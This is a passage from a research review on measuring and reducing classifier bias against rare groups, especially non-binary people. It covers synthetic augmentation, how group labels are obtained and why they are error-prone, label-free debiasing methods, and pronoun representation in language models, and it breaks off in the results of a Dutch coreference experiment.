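The method adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$ to make the new vectors resemble the real ones from the small group and its broader groups, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. All groups share the same weights because a rare group has too few examples to learn its own. For negative examples, the method instead learns a separate weight for each position in the vector.

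The next table compares a classifier trained on the original data with one trained on the original and generated data. Every attribute has two values.

| Task | Best group's false positive rate | Worst group's false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.18 → 0.06 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Anxiety | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.51 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Numeracy | 0.21 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

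Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the method avoids levelling down, because both the best and the worst group improve, but they do not report the groups' true positive rates. Balanced accuracy gives the positive and negative classes equal weight. If the overall false positive rate for hate speech fell by about 0.1, as it did for the best and worst groups, the true positive rate must also have fallen by about 0.1 to leave balanced accuracy unchanged. The classifier would then flag fewer harmless tweets partly because it flags fewer tweets altogether.

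The choice of broader groups also mattered less than the method's rationale suggests. Maheshwari and colleagues repeated the hate speech experiment with tweets from groups that share no members with the target group, such as women over 45 when the target was men under 45. Unfairness, on their α-intersectional measure, was 0.29 with these unrelated groups, 0.27 with the correct broader groups and 0.46 without generated data. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding varied examples rather than from their connection to the target group. On celebrity photos, the correct broader groups had a clearer advantage as the number of attributes grew.

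The method can also miss what is distinctive about a combination. In the earlier example of $x=ab$, $x$ separates women of colour from white women but has the same distribution among all women, all white people and all people of colour. Examples generated as weighted sums of examples from these broader groups therefore have the same distribution for women of colour as for white women, whatever the weights.

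### Text written by language models

A large language model can write new texts about a rare group, drawing on what it learned from its own training data. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Nallapuneni, 2025) proposes using one to write counterfactual examples for underrepresented groups while keeping the original labels.

The evidence on rare labels is more detailed. Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, used GPT-4o to write extra examples for two tasks, recognising nostalgic sentences in party manifestos and speeches that leaders gave abroad. Each prompt contained five randomly chosen originals and asked for a text with the same general ideas but different content and sentence structure.

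With at least 75 originals, adding generated texts worked about as well as having the full set of 151 real sentences or 218 real speeches. With 50 originals, the measured performance was 2% to 4% too high, because the generated texts resembled one another and were easier to recognise than new real ones. Timoneda expects this problem to grow below 50. A cell with five tweets is far below 50, and every prompt would draw on the same five tweets.

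These experiments concern a text's topic, not its author or the group it describes. A group may be harder to imitate than a topic, because the model can resort to stereotypes. Suppose it writes 1,000 biographies of Muslim women who are surgeons, and most mention charity work or overcoming prejudice. A classifier trained on these may learn to rely on those details and miss real Muslim women surgeons whose biographies discuss only surgery.

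*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tests whether biases in generated text carry over to models trained on it. The experiments vary the proportion of biased text in the training data and measure the effects on ten classification and generation tasks, mainly using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper also evaluates three ways to reduce the inherited bias. It focuses mainly on gender and culture and leaves racial and socioeconomic biases to later work.

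More realistic synthetic data may not solve the problem. In Maheshwari and colleagues' hate speech experiment, a classifier was only 57% accurate at telling real vectors from generated ones, where chance is 50%. A more complex generator made the two almost indistinguishable, but the trade-off between fairness and accuracy got worse. The researchers suspect that the more realistic data reproduced more of the original bias.

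A developer therefore has to test the classifier on real texts from the rare group, even if most of its training texts are synthetic. If the group has only five real texts, using all five as examples for the generator leaves none for the test.

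## Where can group labels come from, and what can be done without them?

To compare error rates between groups, a developer has to know which group each test text belongs to. People can state their own group. A program can look for pronouns in the text, or guess from a name, a photo or a writing style. Annotators can mark the groups that a text mentions. Each source misses some people completely:

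| Source | Whose group it records | Who it can't record correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Author or subject | People who decline to answer, or whose answer isn't on the form |
| Pronouns in the text | Subject | Non-binary people whose text uses "he" or "she"; any group defined by race, religion or age |
| Guesses from names, photos or style | Author or subject | Anyone outside the program's categories, which usually means every non-binary person |
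| Annotators | Groups the text mentions | Groups missing from the annotators' list; the author's own group |

### Asking people

Self-report is the best evidence of how people identify, and checking the other sources requires it. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), which examines the use of names to infer gender and race, argues that nobody can reasonably estimate the error of such guesses in a new setting without asking the people concerned.

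People's answers still depend on the options the form offers. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out that a choice between "male" and "female" makes non-binary users misgender themselves. Adding options helps only if researchers keep the answers separate in their analysis. In the survey behind *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), 25 people said they were trans and 40 declined to answer that question. The researchers wanted at least 30 people per group, so they did not compare trans respondents with others. They also merged non-binary, genderfluid, agender and several other answers into "other genders". When they examined combinations of attributes, they reduced each attribute to two values, majority and minority.

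### Reading pronouns

Pronouns are easy to obtain as gender labels but unreliable. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people, of whom 16 used "they", five used "she", three used "he" and one used "xe". Six used more than one set. Some non-binary people accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere, so their professional biographies may use only "she" and not show that they are non-binary. Some people who use "they" are not non-binary.

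The survey covered 19 people, too few to show how common each pronoun is. All of them knew something about AI, and all but two were white.

### Guessing from names and photos

Programs that guess gender from a first name usually look up the name in records such as US Social Security data. Programs that guess race often use census data on surnames. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applied four gender tools to computer science faculty and notes that such tools return only two genders, so they could not correctly label any non-binary person. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes earlier research in which every tool mislabeled all 139 non-binary respondents, and gender errors were 3.5 times as common for women as for men.

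*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* reports that the overall error rates of these tools range from 4.6% to 86%, and reach 100% for some subgroups. Part of the error comes from turning probabilities into labels. If 60% of the people with a certain name are women and a program labels everyone with that name female, it is wrong about the other 40%, and all of its errors count people as women who aren't.

The errors can also be intersectional. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that surname-based guesses are noticeably less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men in the same groups, partly because women take a partner's surname. The misclassified women also differ politically from other women of their racial group, so an audit that relies on surnames would miss a non-random subset of Asian and Hispanic women.

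Photos raise similar problems. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) tested a face-analysis program and several name-based ones, using four racial groups and two genders. A photo shows a person's appearance, which may reveal little about their gender identity or religion. The gender, age and race labels for Huang and colleagues' hate speech tweets have this limitation because they come from profile photos.

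### Guessing from writing

*Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three programs that guess an author's gender from text. None has a non-binary category, and one labelled more than 91% of the comments by non-binary authors as female.

Jaiswal and colleagues then trained BERT to choose between male, female and non-binary. When tested on the same site it was trained on, the model was right 84% of the time for Reddit comments and 67% for Tumblr posts. But when tested on the other site, it was right only 37% or 38% of the time, hardly better than the 36% it would get by always answering "male".

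The Reddit labels may explain some of this. The commenters themselves supplied about a fifth of them. For the rest, Jaiswal and colleagues assumed that everyone who comments in a forum for non-binary people is non-binary. Their example comments from non-binary authors discuss pronouns and the queer community, so the model may have learned to recognise those topics instead of anything about the author, in which case it would miss a non-binary person writing about football.

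### Asking annotators what a text mentions

The labels in Civil Comments, the collection of online comments Surana used, describe the groups a comment mentions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed crowd workers each comment and asked, for instance, which genders it referred to (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). People can recognise references that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

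The four gender options were "male", "female", "transgender" and "other gender". There was no option for non-binary people, so workers could label comments about them "transgender", "other gender" or neither.

Group labels also depend on how researchers combine the workers' answers. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) counts a group as mentioned only if more than half of the workers marked it. If four of ten workers realise that a comment concerns a transgender person, the comment doesn't get that label. This rule is most likely to miss references that only insiders understand.

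The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a set of 39,565 social media posts, has finer categories. Its annotators could mark non-binary people, transgender men and transgender women as separate targets, and they also reported their own gender, race, religion and other attributes. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used this information to show that annotators' judgements of hate vary with their own attributes and with those of the target. The labels treated as correct in a fairness test therefore depend partly on who supplied them.

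### How many rare cases do the datasets contain?

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, recruited US adults for conversations with language models and asked participants for their gender. Their sample gives a sense of how many non-binary people a study can expect if it does not seek them out:

| Dataset | What is counted | Women | Transgender | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
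| Civil Comments | Comments that mention the group | 53,429 | 2,499 | No such option |
| Measuring Hate Speech, targets | Annotators' marks | 27,889 | 10,640 | 2,116 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, annotators | People | 4,426 of 7,950 | 67 | 59 |
| *A Cracked Mirror* | People | 585 of 1,060 | Not given | 15 |

Three more participants in the last study were genderfluid and one was agender. Fadaei and colleagues decided it would be irresponsible to compare these participants statistically with the much larger groups of women and men. If the same share of participants called themselves non-binary, a study would need about 7,000 participants to include 100 who did.

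Even a large dataset can leave few test examples for some groups. Only about 450,000 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments have identity labels. Of these, 2,499 mention transgender people, and workers judged 21% of those to be toxic. If a developer reserved a tenth of the 2,499 for testing, the TPR for this group would be calculated from about 53 toxic comments. Duchêne and colleagues score only groups with more than 500 test comments, so they would leave out a group with only about 250.

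In Measuring Hate Speech, several annotators usually judged the same post, so the 2,116 marks for non-binary people cover fewer than 2,116 posts. The annotators' demographics also differ greatly from the targets'. Muslims are the target in 12,509 marks, but only 56 annotators were Muslim.

Combinations of groups are even rarer. About 9% of the annotators are Black, so if race and religion were unrelated to gender, about five of the 59 non-binary annotators would be Black and probably at most one would be Muslim. Giorgi and colleagues think the corpus is well suited to intersectional analysis but leave it to later work. Such analysis may be feasible for the more common targets, such as Black women, but hardly feasible for combinations that include non-binary annotators.

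### The arithmetic of guessing a rare group

A program that could recognise non-binary people fairly well would still produce poor labels, because they are a small share of the population. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people are non-binary. The program finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
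| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 flagged people, or 29%, are non-binary. If $p$ is the group's share of the population, $r$ the share of the group that the program finds and $f$ the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

This depends heavily on $p$. Non-binary authors wrote 27% of the comments that Jaiswal and colleagues used to train and test their model. With that share, about 94% of the same program's flags would be correct, so good results on such data are little evidence of how well a program would perform in the general population. For 90% of the flags to be correct when $p$ is 1%, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 other people.

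Wrong flags also hide unfairness. Suppose all 10,000 people are surgeons, and a profession classifier recognises 60% of those who are non-binary and 80% of the rest. If the errors of the two programs are unrelated, the measured TPRs are

$$0.29\times0.6+0.71\times0.8\approx0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.80$$

for flagged and unflagged people. The real gap is 20 percentage points, but an audit would find about six.

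An auditor who knew the guesser's error rates could correct for this by multiplying the measured gap by 3.5, but that would also multiply the sampling error by 3.5. To find the error rates, the auditor would also need self-reported labels from similar texts, since the models of Jaiswal and colleagues failed when moved from one site to another.

If the errors of the program that guesses group labels are related to those of the profession classifier, even the direction of the measured gap can be wrong. For example, the first program may identify mainly non-binary people who write about being non-binary, while the classifier does worst on non-binary people who don't.

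### Should developers collect the labels?

The main argument for collecting labels is that nobody can measure or correct a disparity between groups without some information about who belongs to them. Leaving a group out of the data can also lead developers to keep leaving it out. Some of the people Dev and colleagues surveyed said that developers may discard data about non-binary people as outliers, or decide there are too few of them to justify changing a system. Omitting non-binary people from the data makes their numbers look even smaller.

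The strongest objection concerns safety, because a record that someone is transgender could reach an employer or relatives who did not know. Dev and colleagues' respondents warned that systems linking information from different contexts could out people or reveal their deadnames, the birth names they no longer use. Deleting names from a dataset does little to protect very small groups. A table that gave the age, ethnicity and home town of a study's only agender participant might identify them.

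Categories can also do harm. "Non-binary" covers people with quite different identities, and Dev and colleagues note that English terms do not accurately describe some identities in other cultures, such as that of the muxes of Oaxaca, Mexico. A longer list of options reduces this problem but leaves fewer people in each group.

Guessing people's gender avoids the awkwardness of asking, but it doesn't prevent these harms. People can decline to answer a question on a form, but they usually don't know when a program is guessing their gender, so they can't correct a wrong guess. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that people could be harassed if police use such guesses to narrow down suspects in cybercrime cases.

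A reasonable compromise is to ask a limited number of volunteers about their identity, let them choose several answers or write their own, store the answers separately from their accounts, and use them only to test the classifier, which requires far fewer labels than training it. But volunteers may differ from people who keep their identity private. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, more people declined to say whether they were trans than said yes.

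#### What the law allows

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The article does not name gender identity.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It let providers of high-risk AI systems process these sensitive data when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a developer should check the current wording before relying on this exception.

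In the United States, a January 2025 executive order told federal agencies to list only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for a person's sex, and not to ask for gender identity. Data from these forms can't show how many people are non-binary, so developers lose a benchmark for how many non-binary people their own data should contain.

Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, expect AI regulation to prohibit classifiers from learning from protected attributes. Such a rule need not prevent an audit, because a developer can keep group labels away from the classifier and still use them to compare its error rates across groups.

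### Debiasing with few labels

The adversary can learn from a different set of texts than the main classifier, because it needs group labels and the classifier needs task labels. A developer could train the adversary on posts whose authors stated their gender, then use it to debias a hate speech classifier whose training data have no gender labels.

This works only if the signs of gender are similar in both datasets, and the results of Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that they may not be. Their Tumblr model was about 38% accurate on Reddit, and reached 77% only after further training on 5,000 labelled Reddit comments per gender. That many labelled comments may be hard to find for a group that makes up 1% of users.

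Another approach debiases only some predictions and needs group labels for only part of the training data. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) fit LEACE, the linear erasure method, to a fifth of the training data. They run the classifier with and without erasure, then accept the new prediction only where the two sets of probabilities differ most. This avoids retraining the whole classifier. On a set of tweets with balanced groups, a fairness score based on equal TPRs rose from 69.5 to 87.5 out of 100, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.7%. On an imbalanced version, fairness rose from 61.8 to 77.2, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.8%. The method can still require many labels. A fifth of a 100,000-text dataset is 20,000 labels, and only 200 of those would be for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

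### Debiasing with no labels

#### Giving more weight to mistakes

If a developer doesn't know the groups, one option is to protect every group that could exist above a certain size. Let $\ell_i$ be the classifier's loss on text $i$, $N$ the number of texts and $\alpha$ the smallest share a group may have. Robust optimisation over unknown groups then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{|S|\ge\alpha N}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta)$$

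where $S$ can be any set of at least $\alpha N$ texts. The worst such set consists of the texts with the highest losses, so training concentrates on those, whoever wrote them.

A simpler method with a similar aim, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a classifier, finds the training texts it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with more weight on those texts. This helps a group to the extent that its texts are common among the mistakes. Suppose a rare group has 100 of 10,000 texts, and the first classifier gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 10% of the others. It makes 1,020 mistakes, but only 30 are on the rare group's texts. If JTT counts every mistake ten times, the group's share of the total weight rises from 1% to 1.9%. Most of the extra weight goes to other difficult texts, including any with incorrect labels.

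Robust optimisation with $\alpha=0.01$ has the same weakness. It concentrates on the 100 texts with the highest losses. If the rare group's mistakes are no worse than other mistakes, about three of these 100 will come from that group.

#### Training bias detectors

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) adds a small "bias detector" to each layer of a neural network. The detector is given only the layer's output, not the task or the correct label, and predicts whether the main classifier will be right about the text. If it predicts success with high probability, the text is taken to probably contain a shortcut, such as a word associated with women in a nurse's biography.

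They mark these texts as biased, together with all the texts that the classifier gets wrong. At every layer, an adversary then tries to tell marked from unmarked texts, and the network learns to prevent this. An older method, BLIND, also predicts the classifier's success, but simply gives less weight to texts where success is easy to predict.

The main classifier's success can be predictable for reasons unrelated to a protected attribute, such as the length and detail of a biography. On the tweets, all the detectors for BERT were right more than 79% of the time before adversarial training, and Yin and colleagues take this as support for their assumption about shortcuts. But the main classifier was right about 77% of the time on the test data. If its accuracy was similar on the texts used to evaluate the detectors, a detector that always predicted success would have done almost as well.

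#### Describing the groups in words

*Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024) introduces DAFair, a method that uses descriptions of groups instead of labels for each person's group. The developer writes sentences such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman", and the language model turns each into a vector. Training then encourages the vector for each biography to be equally similar to both.

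With $k$ groups, let $x$ be a text's vector and $v_g$ the vector of the description of group $g$. The similarities become shares that add up to 1, and a penalty measures how far these are from equal:

$$d_g=\frac{e^{x\cdot v_g}}{\sum_h e^{x\cdot v_h}}, \qquad \text{penalty}=\ln k+\sum_g d_g\ln d_g$$

For two groups with similarities of 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27% and the penalty is 0.11. The penalty is zero when all similarities are equal. Iskander and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten pairs of descriptions per task and used four randomly chosen pairs at a time.

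The method covers only the groups that someone describes. In the earlier example, texts about non-binary people average (0, 1). If the descriptions of a man and a woman have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a text at (0, 1) is equally similar to both, so the penalty is zero. A classifier can still pick out the texts about non-binary people.

Adding a description of a non-binary person is easy, and Iskander and colleagues mention the extension to more groups in a footnote. But the new vector might not be useful. Dev and colleagues argue that non-binary people appear so rarely in training texts that language models learn poor and unstable representations of the words and pronouns associated with them.

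#### What the tests found

Both papers used BERT on the biographies, with two genders, and on tweets in African-American or Standard American English. Accuracy is a percentage and the TPR gap is in percentage points:

| Paper | Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | None | 86.9 | 13.5 | 77.1 | 24.3 |
| | JTT | 84.9 | 13.2 | 76.2 | 19.1 |
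| | BLIND | 82.6 | 13.6 | 75.9 | 20.2 |
| | MABR | 85.7 | 10.1 | 76.6 | 13.7 |
| Iskander and colleagues | None | 83.4 | 14.7 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| | JTT | 81.3 | 14.2 | 78.1 | 23.7 |
| | BLIND | 82.5 | 13.8 | 76.5 | 22.7 |
| | DAFair | 82.3 | 12.3 | 77.2 | 21.7 |

MABR nearly halved the gap on the tweets and lost only half a point of accuracy. Its gap there was even smaller than the 19.8 points left by nullspace projection, which uses group labels. DAFair's improvements were smaller, but it also beat JTT and BLIND on both datasets. JTT and BLIND hardly changed the gap on the biographies, perhaps because a biography's difficulty has little to do with gender. Neither paper compares MABR with DAFair.

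A few labels can improve DAFair. A second version replaces the written descriptions with the average vector of some labelled texts from each group. It did better than other methods when labels were scarce, but the others did better once there were about 1,000 labelled tweets or 100,000 labelled biographies.

The dialect labels, which stand in for race, are guesses based on the location of the tweet's author. Kuzmin and colleagues write that they used only attributes that users had disclosed, but this doesn't fit the dialect labels in their tweets.

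#### Removing words about protected groups

NLPGuard also works without labels for individual people. It finds the words that most influence an existing classifier, and crowd workers or ChatGPT decide which of them refer to a protected attribute. It then changes the training data, for instance by deleting those words or replacing them with more general ones, so that developers can retrain the classifier. It uses the nine protected categories in the UK's Equality Act, including race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and gender reassignment, a much broader range than MABR and DAFair were tested on.

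In a classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments, up to 23% of the most predictive words referred to protected attributes. NLPGuard reduced the classifier's reliance on these words by 60%, and accuracy rose by 0.8%.

However, Greco and colleagues measure how much the classifier relies on certain words, not how its error rates differ between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that biographies still reveal gender after the most obvious words are removed. A toxicity classifier could stop relying on the word "gay" and still, because of other words, wrongly flag harmless comments about gay people more often than harmless comments about other groups.

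### Can anyone check whether it worked?

A method may need no group labels for training, but measuring a TPR gap always requires them. Yin et al. and Iskander et al. could report gaps because their test data already had labels for two genders and two dialects. Their results give some reason to expect improvements for other groups, but they can't show that any occurred.

Overall performance is no substitute for group labels, because a rare group barely affects it. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the positive cases and the overall TPR is 0.80. The TPR for everyone else would be 0.808 if the classifier missed all of the group's positive cases, and 0.798 if it recognised all of them. A developer who sees only the overall figure can't tell these two situations apart.

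Without group labels, a developer also can't tell how strongly to debias. Yin and colleagues let training continue until accuracy fell to 98% of its highest value, and Iskander and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept accuracy above 97% of the original. Both rules limit the loss of accuracy but don't measure how much bias is removed. For a group that wasn't tested, the same setting might debias too little or make the errors worse. Iskander and colleagues strongly recommend collecting a small labelled set to check the results.

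That set has to include the rare group. To estimate a TPR of about 0.8 to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly 60 positive cases from the group. If the group makes up 1% of surgeons, the developer would need a random sample of about 6,000 surgeons.

Guesses can reduce this number if people check them. The guesser from the earlier example would flag about 210 surgeons, 60 of them non-binary, so the developer could ask only those 210. Borkan and colleagues did something similar for Civil Comments, using earlier models to select some of the comments that workers would label. Asking surgeons about their gender because a program has flagged them is much more intrusive than checking a public comment for a mention of a group, which does little harm. Asking only flagged surgeons also misses the 20% of non-binary surgeons whom the program does not recognise, and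 the classifier may treat them differently from those the program finds.

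## Do methods built for men and women help non-binary people?

Few researchers have tested whether debiasing methods built for men and women help non-binary people. The clearest success is a Dutch experiment in which counterfactual augmentation taught a program to handle gender-neutral pronouns, but the program was not a text classifier and its test texts were not about non-binary people. Researchers who tested text classifiers have found serious errors on texts by or about transgender and non-binary people, but most did not try to debias the classifiers.

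### Why is "non-binary" not simply a third value?

Any method that accepts three groups will accept "non-binary" as the third label, but people don't always fit into one of three groups. Dev and colleagues let the 19 people in their survey tick as many genders as they liked, and got 41 answers. Fourteen of the 19 ticked "non-binary", six "genderqueer", six "agender" (having no gender), three "woman" and two "man".

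The category also overlaps with "transgender", which describes people whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Twelve of the 19 said they were trans, two said they were not, four were unsure and one declined to answer. Many transgender people are simply men or women. According to a profile compiled from public sources in *MISGENDERMENDER* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2024), the actor Elliot Page is both a trans man and non-binary, and uses both "he" and "they". A form that allows only one answer from "man", "woman", "transgender" and "non-binary" can't record both identities.

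Gender can also change over time, so a label may go out of date. Genderfluid people do not identify with one fixed gender, and one of Dev and colleagues' respondents objected to systems that assume a person changes gender at most once, at a clear moment. The right words can depend on the setting too. Hossain and colleagues surveyed 33 people whose gender differed from the one assigned at birth or who had changed the gendered words they use. Some wanted neopronouns in LGBTQ+ settings and "they" elsewhere, so two accurate texts about the same person could use different pronouns.

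Researchers still sometimes treat a person's pronoun as their gender identity. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give language models a sentence with a pronoun and ask which gender the person most likely has. They count only "non-binary" as correct for "xe" and only "female" for "she". A dataset labelled by this rule would have the same flaw as the pronoun labels in Bias in Bios, though the rule may give the best guess about a stranger.

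### Should there be a single third category?

The main argument for a single non-binary category is that it lets a developer measure how well a classifier works for non-binary people. With 60 positive cases from this group, the developer can estimate its TPR to within about 10 percentage points. Dividing the 60 equally among five identities leaves 12 cases each and a margin of about 23 points. Without any non-binary category, the developer could not separate errors that affect non-binary people from the figures for men and women.

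The argument against is that one category hides differences. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of surgeons who are men or women, and the test data include 100 non-binary surgeons:

| Pronoun in the biography | Surgeons | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" | 80 | 0.80 |
| "They" | 15 | 0.70 |
| A neopronoun | 5 | 0.40 |
| All non-binary surgeons | 100 | 0.765 |

The gap for the whole category is only 3.5 points, but the classifier misses most of the surgeons whose biographies use a neopronoun.

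"Non-binary" covers everyone who is not exclusively a man or a woman, so there is little reason to expect similar texts or similar errors across the group. "Women" hides differences too, and an audit can divide either group further. A better option than a single non-binary category is to let people choose several identities and count them in each group they choose. Constrained training and multicalibration both allow overlapping groups. The developer can then report the broad category alongside any smaller groups with enough cases.

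Dev and colleagues raise a deeper objection that this does not answer. They question whether language models should represent gender as a set of discrete values at all, and one of their respondents said that treating "non-binary" as a distinct third gender also erases people. The objection is strongest against programs that guess someone's gender or store it permanently. It is weaker against an audit that uses volunteers' own answers to compare error rates, because the audit does not have to assume that those answers are permanent or complete.

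### What harms do non-binary people expect?

Dev and colleagues asked their respondents to try public demonstrations of three kinds of language software and consider what could go wrong. The first finds names in a text, the second works out which words refer to the same person or thing (coreference resolution), and the third translates. Sixteen of the 19 respondents could think of bad outcomes for non-binary people from each of the first two, and 17 could for translation.

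Some of their examples concern job applications. Non-binary people often choose unusual names, such as a word from nature or a single letter, and a program that doesn't recognise the name might reject the application. Another program might read "they" as plural and credit a person's achievements to a team. One respondent tested a program with two sentences, which said that Alice Smith was on a soccer team and that "they" were the previous season's top scorer. The program linked "they" to the team instead of to Alice.

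Respondents also expected social media filters to flag harmless posts by LGBTQ+ people and miss hateful posts about non-binary people. These harms are plausible, but the answers don't show how common they are. Later tests of classifiers found evidence of both mistakes.

### How well do models represent "they", "xe" and "ze"?

Models learn about words from the texts that contain them, and very few texts contain neopronouns. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in English Wikipedia, computed GloVe word embeddings from it, and tested whether BERT could continue using a pronoun that had just appeared. A typical test item was "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment", followed by a sentence with the pronoun missing.

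| Pronoun | Occurrences in Wikipedia | Nearest words in GloVe | BERT chose the right pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 15 million | his, man, himself | 86.1% |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself | 78.5% |
| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but | 52.1% |
| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf | 0% |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo | 0% |

Even the small counts for neopronouns are too high, because "xe" was usually a company name and "ze" a Polish word. "They" was often plural. The result for "they" may be slightly too pessimistic, because some test sentences continued with "was feeling sick", which is ungrammatical after "they". The zeros for "xe" and "ze" are partly because neither is a whole word in BERT's vocabulary.

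Poor representations can also make a bias test misleading. In GloVe, the cosine similarity to "doctor" is 0.81 for "man", 0.79 for "woman" and 0.04 for "nonbinary". For "nurse", the figures are 0.62, 0.75 and 0.13. A test for occupational stereotypes would therefore find little bias for "nonbinary", but only because its vector has low similarity to that of any occupation. Other associations are clearly negative. The adjectives closest to "transman" include "dishonest" and "careless", while those closest to "man" include "good" and "great".

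#### Is there one gender direction for everyone?

Removing a gender direction from word embeddings requires finding it first. Dev and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a direction for 12 words such as "he" and "woman", for 12 pronoun forms such as "they" and "xir", and for both sets together. The first set's direction was closer to the combined direction (cosine distance 1.48) than the second set's was (1.93). They concluded that a direction meant to cover all genders mainly reflects the difference between men and women.

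If these figures compare one direction per set, they support the opposite conclusion. Principal component analysis finds a line, and the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary. Reversing a direction changes a cosine distance of $d$ to $2-d$, so the distances become 0.52 and 0.07. The combined direction is then almost identical to the one from the non-binary pronouns.

Dev and colleagues' other explanation still fits. They suspect the combined direction separates common words from rare ones, and the non-binary set contains both the very common "they" and the very rare "xir". Removing such a direction would mostly delete information about word frequency and leave much of the gender information in place.

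### Does splitting rare pronouns into pieces matter?

Language models split text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found in *Tokenization Matters* that a widely used tokenization method keeps "her" and "him" whole but splits the neopronoun "xem" into "x" and "em". These fragments also occur in many unrelated words, so they carry little information about the pronoun's grammar. On average, forms of "he" and "she" took 1.20 tokens each, and forms of neopronouns took 1.87.

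Ovalle and colleagues tested a remedy on small language models. They gave each form of "xe" its own token, then trained the models on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the original pronouns with "xe". In one version they adjusted the whole model, and in another only the vectors for the tokens. The test stated a person's pronouns and checked whether the model then chose the right one. These are the results for the smallest model, with "xe" in 10% of the biographies:

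| Further training | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
| Whole model, original tokens | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| Whole model, new tokens | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Token vectors only, new tokens | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The biographies alone helped a little, and adding the new tokens helped much more. The best result for this model was 58.4%, with "xe" in half of the biographies. But the version in the table that did best on "xe" lowered accuracy on "he" by almost 12 points. Ovalle and colleagues accept this loss to help the worst-served group.

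Newer language models handle "they" much better, but Tang and colleagues still found inconsistent results on neopronouns in a test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.

### A direct test in Dutch

Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024), in *Transforming Dutch*, compared two debiasing methods on a coreference resolution program. Dutch is a hard case because its gender-neutral pronouns are recent. About 500 people voted in 2016 on which pronouns to adopt, and non-binary people now use both "hen" and "die". Both words also have older uses, "hen" as the plural "them" and "die" as "that" or "who".

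#### The design

The program used XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages. Van Boven and colleagues trained it for the task on 861 Dutch documents totalling about a million words. In these documents, 79.1% of the third-person pronouns were masculine, and none was a gender-neutral pronoun referring to one person.

They tested the program on four versions of the same documents, each with a different pronoun throughout: "hij" (he), "zij" (she), "hen" or "die". They also replaced names with anonymous codes and words like "mother" with neutral ones like "parent", so that only the pronouns differed between versions. A manual check of 1,111 replacements found 17 errors. The main score is the percentage of pronouns that the program linked to at least one earlier mention of the same person.

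For the first debiasing method, counterfactual augmentation, the researchers rewrote the training documents with "hen" in half of them and "die" in the other half. For the second, delexicalisation, they replaced every third-person pronoun with a tag for its grammatical role, such as "subject" or "possessive". This was meant to teach the program to recognise a pronoun from its position in the sentence, whatever its form. They tried each method both by training the coreference program from scratch and by continuing to train the existing one.

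#### The results

| Training | hij (he) | zij (she) | hen | die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% |
| Delexicalisation, from the beginning | 76.5% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 61.9% |
| Delexicalisation, continued | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% |
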